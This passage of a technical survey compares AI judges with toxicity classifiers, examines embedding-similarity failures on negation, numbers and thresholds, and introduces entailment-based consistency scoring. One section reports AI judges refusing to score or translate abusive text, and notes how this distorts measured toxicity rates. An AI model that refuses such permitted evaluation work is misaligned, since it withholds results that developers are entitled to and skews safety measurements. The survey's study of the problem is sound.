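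The published figures fit this explanation. Bias is the difference between a scorer's overestimates and underestimates, and mean absolute error is their sum, so together they give the share of error in each direction. Underestimates made up about 92% of Perspective's total error and 89% of Detoxify's. An evaluator can reduce errors that mostly go one way by fitting the conversion to a separate set of human ratings. Bias and mean absolute error don't show whether a classifier ranks the sentences correctly, so it is hard to say how much of the gap would remain. A rank correlation would be a fairer test because it would measure the ranking.

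The conversion itself does no harm when the score already measures severity. Scores from judges that answered on the 0–1 scale were converted in the same way, and their average bias was only 0.10. The judges' prompts defined the number as a severity rating, in words close to the raters' instructions. For example, both described a score of 1 on the 1–7 scale as "completely neutral, harmless, or descriptive". This wording helped the judges, but they would have the same advantage over Detoxify in practice, since Detoxify can't be given a new description of the scale. The judges also didn't depend on worked examples. Their average bias was 0.21 with the shortest prompt, which had none.

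The test sentences are a bigger limitation. Grok generated them on request, and the published samples are cleanly written statements, several of them stereotypes about a group. Real comments contain misspellings, disguised slurs and replies that make sense only within a thread. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also left out the most toxic sentences to protect the raters. This removed some of the explicit abuse that classifiers catch best, leaving a larger share of the politely worded prejudice they often miss. The judges' lead would probably be smaller on a forum full of plain insults.

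### The effects of the prompt and the scale

A more detailed prompt brought the toxicity judges closer to the human ratings.

| Prompt | Agreement with people (α) | Size of bias | Size of bias without the −3 to 3 scale | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.910 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Middle | 0.916 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Longest | 0.941 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

These α values are well above the 0.68 that the human raters reached with one another. They don't show that judges are more consistent than people, because each judge's α compares it with an average of fifteen ratings, and averaging removes most of the individual disagreement. The longest prompt added fuller definitions, a procedure and extra examples all at once, so the table can't show which of them helped.

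Much of the improvement in bias came from correcting a problem with one scale. Judges that scored from −3 to 3 rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because 0 looks like a neutral score. A judge might give a harmless sentence 0 to mean that nothing is wrong with it, but 0 is the midpoint of that scale and converts to 4, which the raters' instructions describe as moderately toxic. The longest prompt reduced the problem by explaining what each number meant.

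Changing only the scale shifted one judge's bias by 0.93 points. With the −3 to 3 scale excluded, the choice among the other three shifted bias by only 0.07 points on average. Qwen 3.8 27B was an exception. Its average bias was 0.23 with or without the −3 to 3 scale, so its errors came more from the model than from the scale.

Sentiment, unlike toxicity, has a neutral midpoint, and AI judges scoring it were no more biased on the −3 to 3 scale than on the 1–7 scale. Prompt detail also made little difference for sentiment, with α between 0.963 and 0.964 for all three prompts. Only 3% of the sentiment judges had a mean absolute error above half a point, compared with 83% of the toxicity judges. Human raters also agreed more about sentiment than about toxicity, with an α of 0.86 for sentiment. Toxicity is the vaguer criterion, so its scores depend more on how the prompt is worded.

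No model was the best toxicity judge in all twelve combinations of prompt and scale. Six of the ten models came first in at least one combination, and GLM-5.3 came first in four but ninth in two others. A developer who picks a judge from a single test may therefore pick the model that happened to suit that prompt. Averaging three judges built on different models triples the number of paid calls, but it reduced the bias by about 35% when their prompts and scales could differ too, and by 19% when only the models differed.

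### Why an earlier study found judges weak on toxicity

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) reported much less encouraging results. They ran 11 models on 20 datasets with human labels and found that toxicity and safety were among the properties on which the models agreed with people least. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and nine open ones: two sizes of Llama 3.1, two of Mixtral, Mistral 7B, Command R, Command R+, OLMo and Starling-7B. All are now about two years old or more.

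GPT-4o reached a κ of 0.84 on judging which of two answers followed an instruction and 0.72 on the factual consistency of summaries. On the three toxicity and safety datasets it did far worse:

- ToxicChat, which contains messages from users to a chatbot: 0.49
- Medical-safety, which contains medical questions and answers: 0.01
- DICES-990, which contains chatbot replies in the context of a conversation: −0.24, or worse than chance.

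Only ToxicChat is mainly about abusive language, and its 0.49 averages two sets of labels, one for toxicity and one for attempts to get around a chatbot's rules. Medical-safety covers how serious a medical question is and how risky the answer is. The polite but dangerous answer about wine and tablets would belong in that dataset.

In DICES, annotators judge whether a chatbot's reply is safe. They barely agreed with one another (α was 0.14), and a single annotator's κ with the combined human label was only about 0.27. No judge could have scored high against such labels, but the negative scores arose because the models tended to answer "Unsure" or "Unsafe" and seldom called anything safe. Explaining safety more fully in the prompt did not fix this, and on another part of DICES, labelled by experts, it lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score from −0.13 to −0.36.

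The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Bavaresco and colleagues used older models and mostly tested a broader idea of safety. They also compared models only with people, so their results don't show that Detoxify or Perspective would have done better on the same texts. They found that all the models agreed with people better on human-written text than on machine-written text, which weakens the objection that the 2026 study made the task easier for the judges by using sentences written by Grok.

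Different annotators could also explain some of the contrast. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two groups of people. The average correlation was 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowdworkers, although both groups gave fairly consistent ratings. The study used summaries rather than abusive comments, but a judge's agreement with people on toxicity may depend just as much on who the raters are.

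### Languages other than English

The judges' advantage over toxicity classifiers is less certain outside English. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), researchers at Meta compared three methods on comments in 17 languages. The first gave an AI judge the original comment, the second gave the judge an English translation, and the third scored the translation with toxic-bert, Detoxify's original English model. The third method was the most accurate in six of the seven languages with the least text on the web. Across all 17 languages, it was the most accurate by a small margin.

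The only judge in that comparison was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that also did the translating, so the comparison is weak evidence about what a stronger model could do. The wins may also have little practical value. In a wider search over translators and classifiers, the best translated pipeline had an AUROC below 0.5 in six languages, which is worse than random scoring. Five of the six were Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, whose comments all came from one dataset, so its labels may be at fault. The result was much more useful in Ukrainian, where translation raised the best AUROC to 0.85, from 0.64 for classifiers that had not been trained on similar data.

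GPT-4o-mini, a somewhat better judge, did well in some of the same languages. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025) tested it on HateCheck and on SGHateCheck, a version of HateCheck for Singapore. Its accuracy was 98.7% in English, 98.5% in Chinese, 96.3% in Singlish (Singapore's English-based vernacular), 93.7% in Malay and 93.3% in Tamil. It also agreed with human labels on 93.25% of 400 other texts.

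An accuracy of 98.7% would leave about 48 errors in HateCheck's 3,728 cases, so GPT-4o-mini must have classified most of the counterspeech and negated hate correctly, whereas Perspective flagged nearly all of it. However, both test sets consist of short, purpose-written sentences, and HateCheck had been public for years, so the model may have been trained on it. The error rate was about five times as high in Tamil as in English, so a developer working in Tamil can't rely on an English test of the same judge.

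### Judges that refuse to process abusive text

A trained classifier returns a score for any text it can process, but a general language model may decline to judge harmful material, because its developers trained it to avoid such material and it does not always distinguish judging it from producing it. In tests by Bavaresco and colleagues, GPT-4o gave a usable verdict on only about 35% of the Medical-safety items. Models often explained the medical issue or tried to help instead. GPT-4o did answer every item in ToxicChat, including the abusive messages.

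Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each missing verdict with a random one, which pulls κ towards zero. But refusals were not the main reason for the poor scores on Medical-safety, since Llama 3.1 70B gave a valid answer to 96% of the items and still had a κ of −0.03.

Leaving the refusals out can distort a result even more. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are toxic, and a judge refuses to process ten of the toxic ones but scores the rest correctly. The measured toxicity rate would be 10 out of 90, or 11%, instead of 20%. A model that writes worse abuse could look safer, because the judge would refuse more of its outputs. An evaluator should report the refusal rate next to the score and send the refused texts to another scorer or a person.

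Translating comments before scoring them can also hide toxicity. When the Llama model in *Translate, then Detect* refused to translate a comment, toxic-bert scored the refusal instead of a translation, and a polite refusal is likely to get a low toxicity score. Further training on ordinary translation examples reduced refusals in every language. In a manual check, the retrained model translated every sampled text that the original had apparently refused. The retraining mostly improved toxicity detection in languages with plenty of text on the web, but it could make detection worse in the others.

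### Safety classifiers that read a written policy

Like Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, gpt-oss-safeguard judges text against a written policy. OpenAI released it as an open model in two sizes in October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the model receives the policy together with the text, whereas a conventional classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled training examples.

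In one setup described on Mozilla.ai's reference page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the developer puts the policy in the system message, which holds the model's standing instructions. The model then reasons about the text in writing and ends with VIOLATION or SAFE. The developer can also supply the whole conversation, which gives the model some of the context that is missing when a comment is scored alone.

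OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results for three tests. Two measure F1, one on ToxicChat and the other on a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022. The third applies several policies to each text and counts the text as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every policy.

| Model | ToxicChat (F1) | OpenAI's 2022 dataset (F1) | Every policy right |
|---|---|---|---|
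| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 79.3% | 82.9% | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 79.9% | 82.9% | 43.6% |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal tool) | 81.3% | 82.8% | 52.2% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 81.0% | 79.8% | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.7% | 80.4% | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 75.9% | 78.7% | 32.1% |

The figures in the last column are low partly because a model has to get all seven policies right for a text to count. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven unrelated policies would get all seven right for only 48% of texts. Still, anyone who wants one call to check many rules can expect frequent mistakes.

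With their special training, the safeguard models scored about three to four F1 points higher on ToxicChat than the ordinary gpt-oss models of the same size. The general model gpt-5-thinking, which lacked that training, scored slightly higher still. OpenAI's prompt for ToxicChat was short and adapted from its own policies, so some errors may come from differences between that prompt and the annotators' definition. The smaller safeguard model matched the larger one on both F1 tests, so it makes sense to try it first for a single policy.

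OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. Few developers have that many labels for their own definition of toxicity, and those who do must gather more when the definition changes. The reasoning that gpt-oss-safeguard writes is useful for finding out why a policy gives wrong verdicts, but it doesn't prove that the model applied the policy correctly, because it can contain invented material, including statements that don't reflect the policy in the prompt. OpenAI has also published ready-made policy prompts for protecting teenagers. The first six cover subjects such as graphic violence and dangerous challenges, but none is devoted to insults or hate speech, so a developer who wants to score toxicity still has to write that policy.

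The main drawback of an AI judge is the computing power it needs. The 20-billion-parameter model fits on a graphics processor with 16 GB of memory, as TechInformed reports, so a small team can afford the hardware. But it has roughly 200 times as many parameters as the version of Perspective that answered in 45 milliseconds, and it writes out its reasoning before each verdict. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of the total computing power.

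OpenAI saves money by using both kinds of scorer. For subjects such as self-harm, a reasoning model reads only the texts that small, fast classifiers flag as potentially relevant. If a platform receives a million messages a day and the classifier flags 3% of them, the reasoning model reads 30,000. Because the reasoning model can correct false alarms but not missed abuse, the classifier needs a low cut-off. Perspective's AUROC of 0.83 on ToxiGen suggests that a toxicity classifier could do this first screening.

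## Semantic similarity and what it misses

Semantic similarity is how close two texts are in meaning. The usual embedding score reduces it to a single number, but two texts can be close in at least four ways.

| Relation | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | Do not drink alcohol with these tablets. | Some people drink alcohol with these tablets. |
| Same meaning | Do not drink alcohol. | Avoid alcohol. |
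| Second follows from first | Take one tablet twice a day with food. | Take the tablets with food. |
| Same facts | Take one tablet twice a day with food. | Good news! You only need two tablets a day, one at a time, each with a meal. |

The texts in the last pair differ in tone, so some readers would not call them equivalent, but both give the same dose and condition.

Entailment, the "follows from" relation, works in only one direction. The full instruction entails "Take the tablets with food", but the shorter sentence doesn't entail the full instruction because it omits the dose. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) expresses the difference with sets. If $F(T)$ is the set of facts that a text $T$ states, two texts state the same facts when $F(T_1) = F(T_2)$, and $T_1$ entails $T_2$ when $F(T_2) \subseteq F(T_1)$. The usual similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't show which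 text entails the other.

Human similarity ratings also mix these relations. In the STS Benchmark, a widely used set of rated sentence pairs, texts on different topics score 0 on a scale converted to run from 0 to 1. Texts that share only a topic score 0.2, roughly equivalent texts with an important difference score 0.6, and completely equivalent texts score 1. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) points out that this scale mainly reflects topic and doesn't treat negation separately. An embedding model's scores can therefore match the ratings closely even if the model places a sentence near its opposite.

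### From a sentence to an embedding

An embedding model splits a text into tokens and gives each token a vector, which it adjusts to the surrounding words. *Pooling* then reduces these vectors to one, for example by averaging them or by keeping only the last. LangCheck's default model, all-mpnet-base-v2, produces a vector of 768 numbers regardless of the text's length.

Developers train these models on pairs of texts that belong together, such as two paraphrases or a question and its answer. For each text $A$, the model should score its partner $P$ above the other texts in the same training batch. Adeola uses a common form of this *contrastive* penalty:

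$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\,s(A,P)/\tau}}{\sum_{D} e^{\,s(A,D)/\tau}}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity of two texts, the sum runs over the partner and all the wrong candidates, and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.05, the partner scores 0.8 and the only wrong candidate scores 0.7. The fraction is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.13. If the wrong candidate's score falls to 0.5, the penalty falls to about 0.002. Most wrong candidates in a batch are about a different topic, so a model can get a low penalty by learning to tell topics apart, without learning much about the word "not".

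The usual choice for $s$ is the cosine, which for two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

For the short vectors $a = (3, 4)$ and $b = (4, 3)$, the dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24/(5×5), or 0.96. Doubling $b$ to (8, 6) changes its length but not its direction, so the cosine stays at 0.96. Replacing $b$ with (4, −3) puts the two vectors at a right angle, so the cosine is 0.

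### BERTScore and COMET

Pooling discards detail, and *BERTScore* (2019) avoids it by comparing the two texts token by token. It matches each token of the reference to the most similar token of the output and averages these similarities. With $r_1$ to $r_n$ for the reference vectors and $o_j$ for any output vector, all scaled to length 1, this average is the recall:

$$R = \frac{\max_j (r_1 \cdot o_j) + \max_j (r_2 \cdot o_j) + \dots + \max_j (r_n \cdot o_j)}{n}$$

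Precision does the same in the other direction, from each output token to its closest reference token, and the final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Suppose the reference is "Do not drink alcohol" and the output is "Drink alcohol". With invented similarities, "drink" and "alcohol" match at 0.95, "do" at 0.60 and "not" at 0.50. Recall is 0.75, but precision is 0.95 because both output words have close matches, and the final score is 0.84. The missing "not" lowers the score less in a longer text. If both texts also contain the leaflet's other sentence, and its eight words match at 0.98 each, the score rises to 0.94.

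BERTScore has an optional weighting that gives rare words more influence. This helps with names and technical terms, but "not" is a common word, so the weighting makes a lost negation count for even less. Some users rescale the scores because even unrelated texts score high. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the formula as $(R - b)/(1 - b)$, where $R$ is recall and $b$ is a baseline score. With a baseline of 0.80, a recall of 0.90 becomes 0.50. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change their order.

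*COMET* (2020) introduced a family of learned metrics for machine translation that score an output using both the source and the reference. A multilingual encoder turns each text into token vectors, a pooling layer reduces these to one vector per text, and another network predicts a quality score from the three vectors. Another version is trained on pairs of translations to move the better translation's vector closer to those of the source and the reference.

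COMET therefore predicts a human rating, and the meaning of its score depends on the ratings in its training data. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) trained the same design on three kinds of label: how much editing a translation needed, a weighted count of its errors, and people's direct ratings. As with a toxicity classifier, a user who wants a different definition of quality needs a scorer trained on different labels.

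Metrics trained on ratings can still miss negation. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) cites Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), who found such metrics insensitive to it.

### Negation, numbers and reversed roles

A crude model helps explain why small edits barely change the cosine similarity. Suppose every word has its own vector at right angles to all the others, and a text's embedding is the average of its word vectors. The leaflet has twelve different words. Removing "not" leaves eleven, so the cosine similarity between the old and new texts is $11/\sqrt{12 \times 11}$, or about 0.96.

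| Change | Text after the change | Cosine in the crude model |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" removed | Take one tablet twice a day with food. Do drink alcohol. | 0.96 |
| Number swapped | Take one tablet once a day with food. Do not drink alcohol. | 0.92 |
| Roles reversed | "The tablets can weaken other medicines" becomes "Other medicines can weaken the tablets" | 1.00 |
| Faithful restatement | Swallow a pill each morning and evening during meals; avoid alcohol. | 0.17 |

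All three harmful changes score far above the harmless one. Real embedding models do much better, because they give "pill" and "tablet" similar vectors and adjust each vector to its neighbours. But Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, argue that the tendency remains. They draw on a geometric result by Kang and colleagues (2025). If a phrase's embedding has to stay close to the embeddings of all its parts and away from unrelated content, its best position is roughly the sum of the parts' embeddings. A sum is the same in any order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" end up in nearly the same place. The proof assumes an idealised space, so it explains the tendency but doesn't predict particular scores.

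Token matching can still miss a negation or swapped roles. Ralev and colleagues tested MaxSim, a search method that, like BERTScore's recall, matches each token to its closest counterpart in the other text. MaxSim ranked relevant texts well but gave near-perfect scores to sentences with a negation or swapped roles. A small network trained on the whole grid of token similarities separated these sentences much better.

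Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, give an example from US federal regulations, a sentence announcing that additional grant funding may be available. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. Changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98, so the negation scored closer to the original than the harmless rewording did. This is one long sentence and one embedding model, SONAR, and the rewording added two words where the negation added one. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared negations with harmless insertions more systematically and found that some models distinguished the two and others did not.

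Cao's test covers far more sentences. He took sentence pairs from the STS Benchmark, used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair, and checked whether eight general-purpose embedding models placed that sentence closer to its partner or to its negation. One pair was "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", whose similarity people had rated 0.96. The model gte-base-en-v1.5 scored this pair 0.82, but scored the first sentence and its negation 0.94.

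The outcome depended on how similar people had found the original pair:

- For pairs rated below 0.2, the negation was closer in 99.27% of cases. This is arguably correct, since the partner was usually about something else.
- For pairs rated from 0.6 to 0.8, the negation was closer in 51.57% of cases.
- For pairs rated above 0.8, which are close to paraphrases, the partner was closer in 77.25% of cases, so the negation won almost a quarter of the time.

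LangCheck's default model chose the paraphrase over the negation in only 71.45% of cases. On a harder test that combines negations with antonyms, it picked the correct paraphrase out of three candidates 31.32% of the time, slightly below chance. The eight newer models averaged 58.64%, and gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, a much larger model, reached about 82%. A better embedding model therefore reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them.

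Numbers cause similar trouble. "Blood pressure is 120/80 mmHg" and "blood pressure is 180/110 mmHg" have almost the same wording but describe very different patients. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models a question such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that differed only in the number, for example 20% and 5%. The right answer was closer to the question 54% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. The models did best with numbers such as 0.8, at 62%, and did no better than chance with four-digit whole numbers. This test is harder than spotting a changed number, because the model must also represent that 20% is over 15%.

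Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 models on simple measurements, which have a clear correct order. When comparing one measurement with two others, the models rated the nearer value as more similar 68% of the time on average, and the best model did so 75% of the time. Two of the most downloaded models placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because the first two look more alike as text. Larger versions of the same model were not reliably better. An embedding score is therefore poor evidence that a rewrite has preserved a dose or a date.

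### An audit of similarity checks in use

Software for AI agents often compares two texts by cosine similarity and applies a fixed cut-off. For example, an evaluator in LlamaIndex, a library for building AI applications, accepts an answer by default if its similarity to the reference is at least 0.8. Developers also use such checks to decide whether a stored answer fits a new question, or whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing.

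Frias audited a rewriting check, used in production, that was supposed to raise an alarm when the cosine similarity between the old and new instructions fell below 0.60. He tested it on 56 changes that broke the meaning, and it caught none of them, because the lowest similarity was 0.832. When "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" was changed to an instruction to administer the drug, the similarity was 0.9608.

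A stricter cut-off would not have saved the check. No cut-off had a balanced accuracy above 0.58, even when Frias chose it on the test data. The 15 faithful rewrites often changed more words than the harmful edits did, so many of them had lower cosines. The AUROC for each kind of harmful change shows this, with 0.5 as chance and lower values meaning that the check tended to rank faithful rewrites as worse:

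| Change to the instruction | First test set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Different quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Constraint deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Changing "must" to "should" was a worse case than negation. The edit replaces one word and looks harmless, but it can turn a safety rule into a suggestion.

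Part of the effect arises because people usually need to change only a word or two to reverse a meaning, while a faithful restatement replaces most of the words. To separate wording from meaning, Frias wrote four variants of each instruction. Two agreed with it and two contradicted it, and each pair had one version close to the original wording and one distant from it. When he compared only close contradictions with distant agreements, AUROC was at most 0.04 for all nine embedding set-ups on two tasks. When he compared variants with equal word overlap, AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. For close variants alone, the two best set-ups reached 0.79 to 0.90.

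The better embedding models therefore carry information about reversals, but differences in wording usually obscure it. Switching the production check to one of these models did not help on the separately written texts, where balanced accuracy was 0.433. Frias also used the texts from the controlled test to build a rule based on both word overlap and cosine. This rule reached 0.750 on the first test set for the production check but only 0.533 on the separately written one, so a team that had tested the rule only on its own examples would have thought it worked.

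Frias examined one deployed system, used ten pairs per combination in the controlled test and had one annotator label them. A language model generated the texts, which were all short instructions about software or clinical work. The exact error rates may not apply elsewhere, but the results agree in direction with Cao's much larger test. Frias recommends that a system's tests include pairs that share wording but differ in meaning, since the four test suites he inspected contained none.

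### Why thresholds do not carry over

Even for ordinary text, a cosine of 0.8 has no fixed meaning. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) ran six embedding models on the same 1,379 sentence pairs from the STS Benchmark. People had given 24.5% of these pairs similarity scores of 0.8 or more.

| Embedding model | Pairs with a cosine of 0.8 or more | Share of these that people also rated 0.8 or more | Same share after calibration |
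|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 26.1% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 26.9% | 63.9% | 85.0% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| e5-base | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

A developer who replaced all-mpnet with gte-base and kept the same cut-off would accept almost five times as many pairs, and most of them would be wrong. Yet gte-base is better at ranking pairs. Its rank correlation with human judgments was 0.854, compared with 0.813 for all-mpnet.

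The models differ because each one packs its embeddings into its own part of the space, so even unrelated texts can have a high cosine. One reason is the temperature in the training penalty. If a partner scores 0.85 and a wrong candidate 0.80, the fraction in the penalty is 0.73 at a temperature of 0.05 but 0.99 at a temperature of 0.01. A model trained at 0.01, as e5 was, can therefore reach a low penalty with tiny gaps between scores, and nearly all its scores can fall in a narrow, high band.

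The problem also occurs with program code. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026), which looks for reused code, found that the largest suitable threshold among its models was 1.73 times the smallest.

Tacheny's solution is to convert each model's cosines to the human scale with a curve fitted on rated pairs. One such curve is

$$g(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as + b)}}$$

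where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model. With the invented values $a = 20$ and $b = -17$, a cosine of 0.80 becomes 0.27 and a cosine of 0.95 becomes 0.88. After this correction, a cut-off of 0.8 had nearly the same precision for all six models, as the last column of the table shows.

The calibration curve always rises, so it never reverses the order of two pairs. If a negated sentence scored above a paraphrase before calibration, it can't score below the paraphrase afterwards. The calibrated scores also depend on the ratings used to fit the curve. On two other datasets, where people had rated how *related* two sentences were, the calibrated scores were too low, probably because related sentences need not mean the same thing. A developer should fit the curve on pairs that resemble the ones it will be used on, and refit it after changing the model.

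### Attempts to make embeddings sensitive to facts

Cao's repair leaves the embedding model as it is. A cosine is a sum with one term for each position in the vectors, so he calculated which positions tended to favour a paraphrase over a negation and gave those more weight. On the STS pairs, the average accuracy of the eight models rose from 77.25% to 81.93%, while their correlation with human ratings fell by about one point. On the harder test with antonyms, only 200 training examples raised the average from 59% to 74%, though about a quarter of the answers were still wrong.

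Retraining the model can do more damage. Ralev and colleagues added negated and reordered sentences to the training data as wrong candidates. Scores for negated sentences fell, as intended, but a standard measure of how well the models find relevant texts also dropped, by 8% to 9% for three small models and by 40% for a larger one. It is apparently hard to use a single vector both to detect such changes and to find relevant texts.

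In the more ambitious *Focus On Facts*, Adeola collected about 83,000 passages from Wikipedia, scientific abstracts, short stories and logic problems. A language model wrote two versions of each passage: one that kept all the facts but changed the style, and one that kept nearly all the wording but changed one fact, such as "magnesium" to "beryllium". Adeola then trained a small embedding model with 80 million parameters to place the faithful version closer to the original than the altered one.

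The model placed the faithful version closer in only 0.42% of 8,327 test cases before training and in 29.37% afterwards. The gap between the two versions shifted toward the faithful one in 98.5% of cases, and its average rose from −0.165 to +0.033. The average is now positive, even though the model still gets most cases wrong, because the gaps are larger on average in the cases it gets right. On a separate dataset, the average similarity between different styles of the same text also rose, from 0.79 to 0.96.

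The test is unusually severe because the originals and altered copies both averaged 116 words, while the faithful versions the model had to match to the originals averaged 574. Longer rewrites did score worse with the untrained model. Nobody systematically checked whether the generated versions were faithful. Adeola also compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so a larger embedding model might do better without special training.

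Adeola lists several costs:

- **Omission.** The model penalises a text for leaving facts out, even when everything it says is correct. A football summary that experts rated 5 out of 5 for consistency fell from 0.91 to 0.45.
- **Names.** Shared names can outweigh false claims about them. A summary about Liverpool players with invented claims, which experts rated 2 out of 5, rose from 0.41 to 0.89.
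- **Compression.** The model gives high scores to many unrelated or conflicting pairs. On a standard entailment dataset, the average cosine of contradictory pairs rose from 0.30 to 0.80.
- **Other tasks.** A simple classifier that used the embeddings to predict entailment, contradiction or neither fell from 71% accuracy to 53%. Correlation with experts' consistency ratings of 1,600 summaries fell from 0.21 to 0.02.

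The first drawback is that a model trained to give high scores to texts with the same facts will mark down any summary, because summaries leave facts out. Adeola therefore presents the model as a rough fingerprint of a text's facts and advises against using it as a general measure of factuality.

### Where similarity fits

Semantic similarity works best when two texts should say the same thing and the likely error is drifting off the subject. If a program rewrites a rude comment politely, a low cosine similarity is a useful sign that the message has been lost. Similarity scores can agree with human judgments of content preservation better than an AI judge does. They also suit paraphrase search, because they can find candidates among millions of texts with very little computing power.

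Semantic similarity is also good for finding near-duplicates, provided that something else checks the candidates before the program deletes any. LangChain, another library for AI applications, has a filter that treats documents as redundant at a cosine similarity of 0.95. In Frias's tests, the filter dropped the document that disagreed with the original in 20% to 90% of cases, depending on the embedding model.

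For short answers with a good reference, similarity scoring can match "the French capital, Paris" to "Paris", which an exact comparison would reject. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) describes the usual method, which is to mark an answer correct if its BERTScore against the reference reaches a threshold. This is riskier when the answer is a number or a yes or no. On Frias's deliberately difficult pairs, LlamaIndex's evaluator accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers. A program can at least compare the numbers in the two texts directly, which takes almost no compute.

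A high similarity score doesn't show that an output is true, that its source supports it, or that none of its instructions has been reversed. A low score doesn't prove an error either, because a faithful one-sentence summary of a long article may have a low cosine similarity to it. In Adeola's test on summaries, the untrained model's similarity scores correlated at 0.41 with experts' ratings of relevance but at only 0.21 with their ratings of consistency. Checking whether a source supports a statement requires a scorer that treats the source and the statement differently. Entailment models do this and are the usual remedy for negation errors, although the one Frias tried on the separately written instructions had an AUROC of only 0.533.

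## Factual consistency and the models that test entailment

A text is *factually consistent* with its source if the source supports all the information in the text. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition, which doesn't depend on what is true outside the source. The examples below apply it to four outputs about the leaflet that reads, "Take one tablet twice a day with food. Do not drink alcohol."

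| Case | Output | True? | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statement absent from the source | Alcohol can damage the liver. | yes | no |
| Faithful summary of a false source (a misprinted leaflet says "ten tablets") | Take ten tablets twice a day. | no | yes |
| Inference | The daily dose is two tablets. | yes | yes |
| Omission | Take one tablet twice a day with food. | yes | yes |

The statement about the liver is correct, but the leaflet doesn't contain it. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) gives the usual convention that a true claim counts as unsupported if the document does not entail it. A checker that accepted true additions would need medical knowledge, and its verdict would no longer depend on the leaflet alone. Language models have difficulty following this convention. Those that Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested tended to accept correct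 facts that were not in the source.

A summary that repeats a misprint from its source is still consistent with that source. If a drug leaflet gives the wrong dose, a developer has to compare the leaflet with something else, such as the manufacturer's records, to catch the error.

The daily dose follows from the leaflet by arithmetic, but other inferences are harder to classify. "The tablets can upset an empty stomach" is a sensible guess at why the leaflet mentions food, but there could be another reason, such as better absorption, so strictly speaking the leaflet doesn't support it. People can't always settle such cases. Peisakhovsky and colleagues removed 181 of 1,586 summaries from their test set because annotators could not tell whether a suspected error was real.

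Leaving out the alcohol warning could hurt somebody, but a consistency scorer should still give the output full marks because it makes no claims beyond those in the leaflet. The language models in the same study often flagged missing details as errors, even though they were prompted to check only what the summary contained.

Consistency with a source also differs from agreement with a reference answer. If the reference is "One tablet, twice a day, with a meal," an output that adds "and avoid alcohol" is consistent with the leaflet but goes beyond the reference. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, point out that tests of open question answering usually compare an answer with a reference answer, whereas tests of summaries use the source document.

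### From entailment to a consistency score

An entailment model usually has two labels besides entailment: *contradiction*, when the first text rules out the second, and *neutral*, when it neither supports the second nor rules it out. If the leaflet is the first text, the model should label "Take the tablets with food" as entailment, "Alcohol is fine" as contradiction and "Alcohol can damage the liver" as neutral. The model gives each label a probability. To build a consistency scorer, a developer uses the source as the first text and the output as the second, and takes the probability of entailment as the score.

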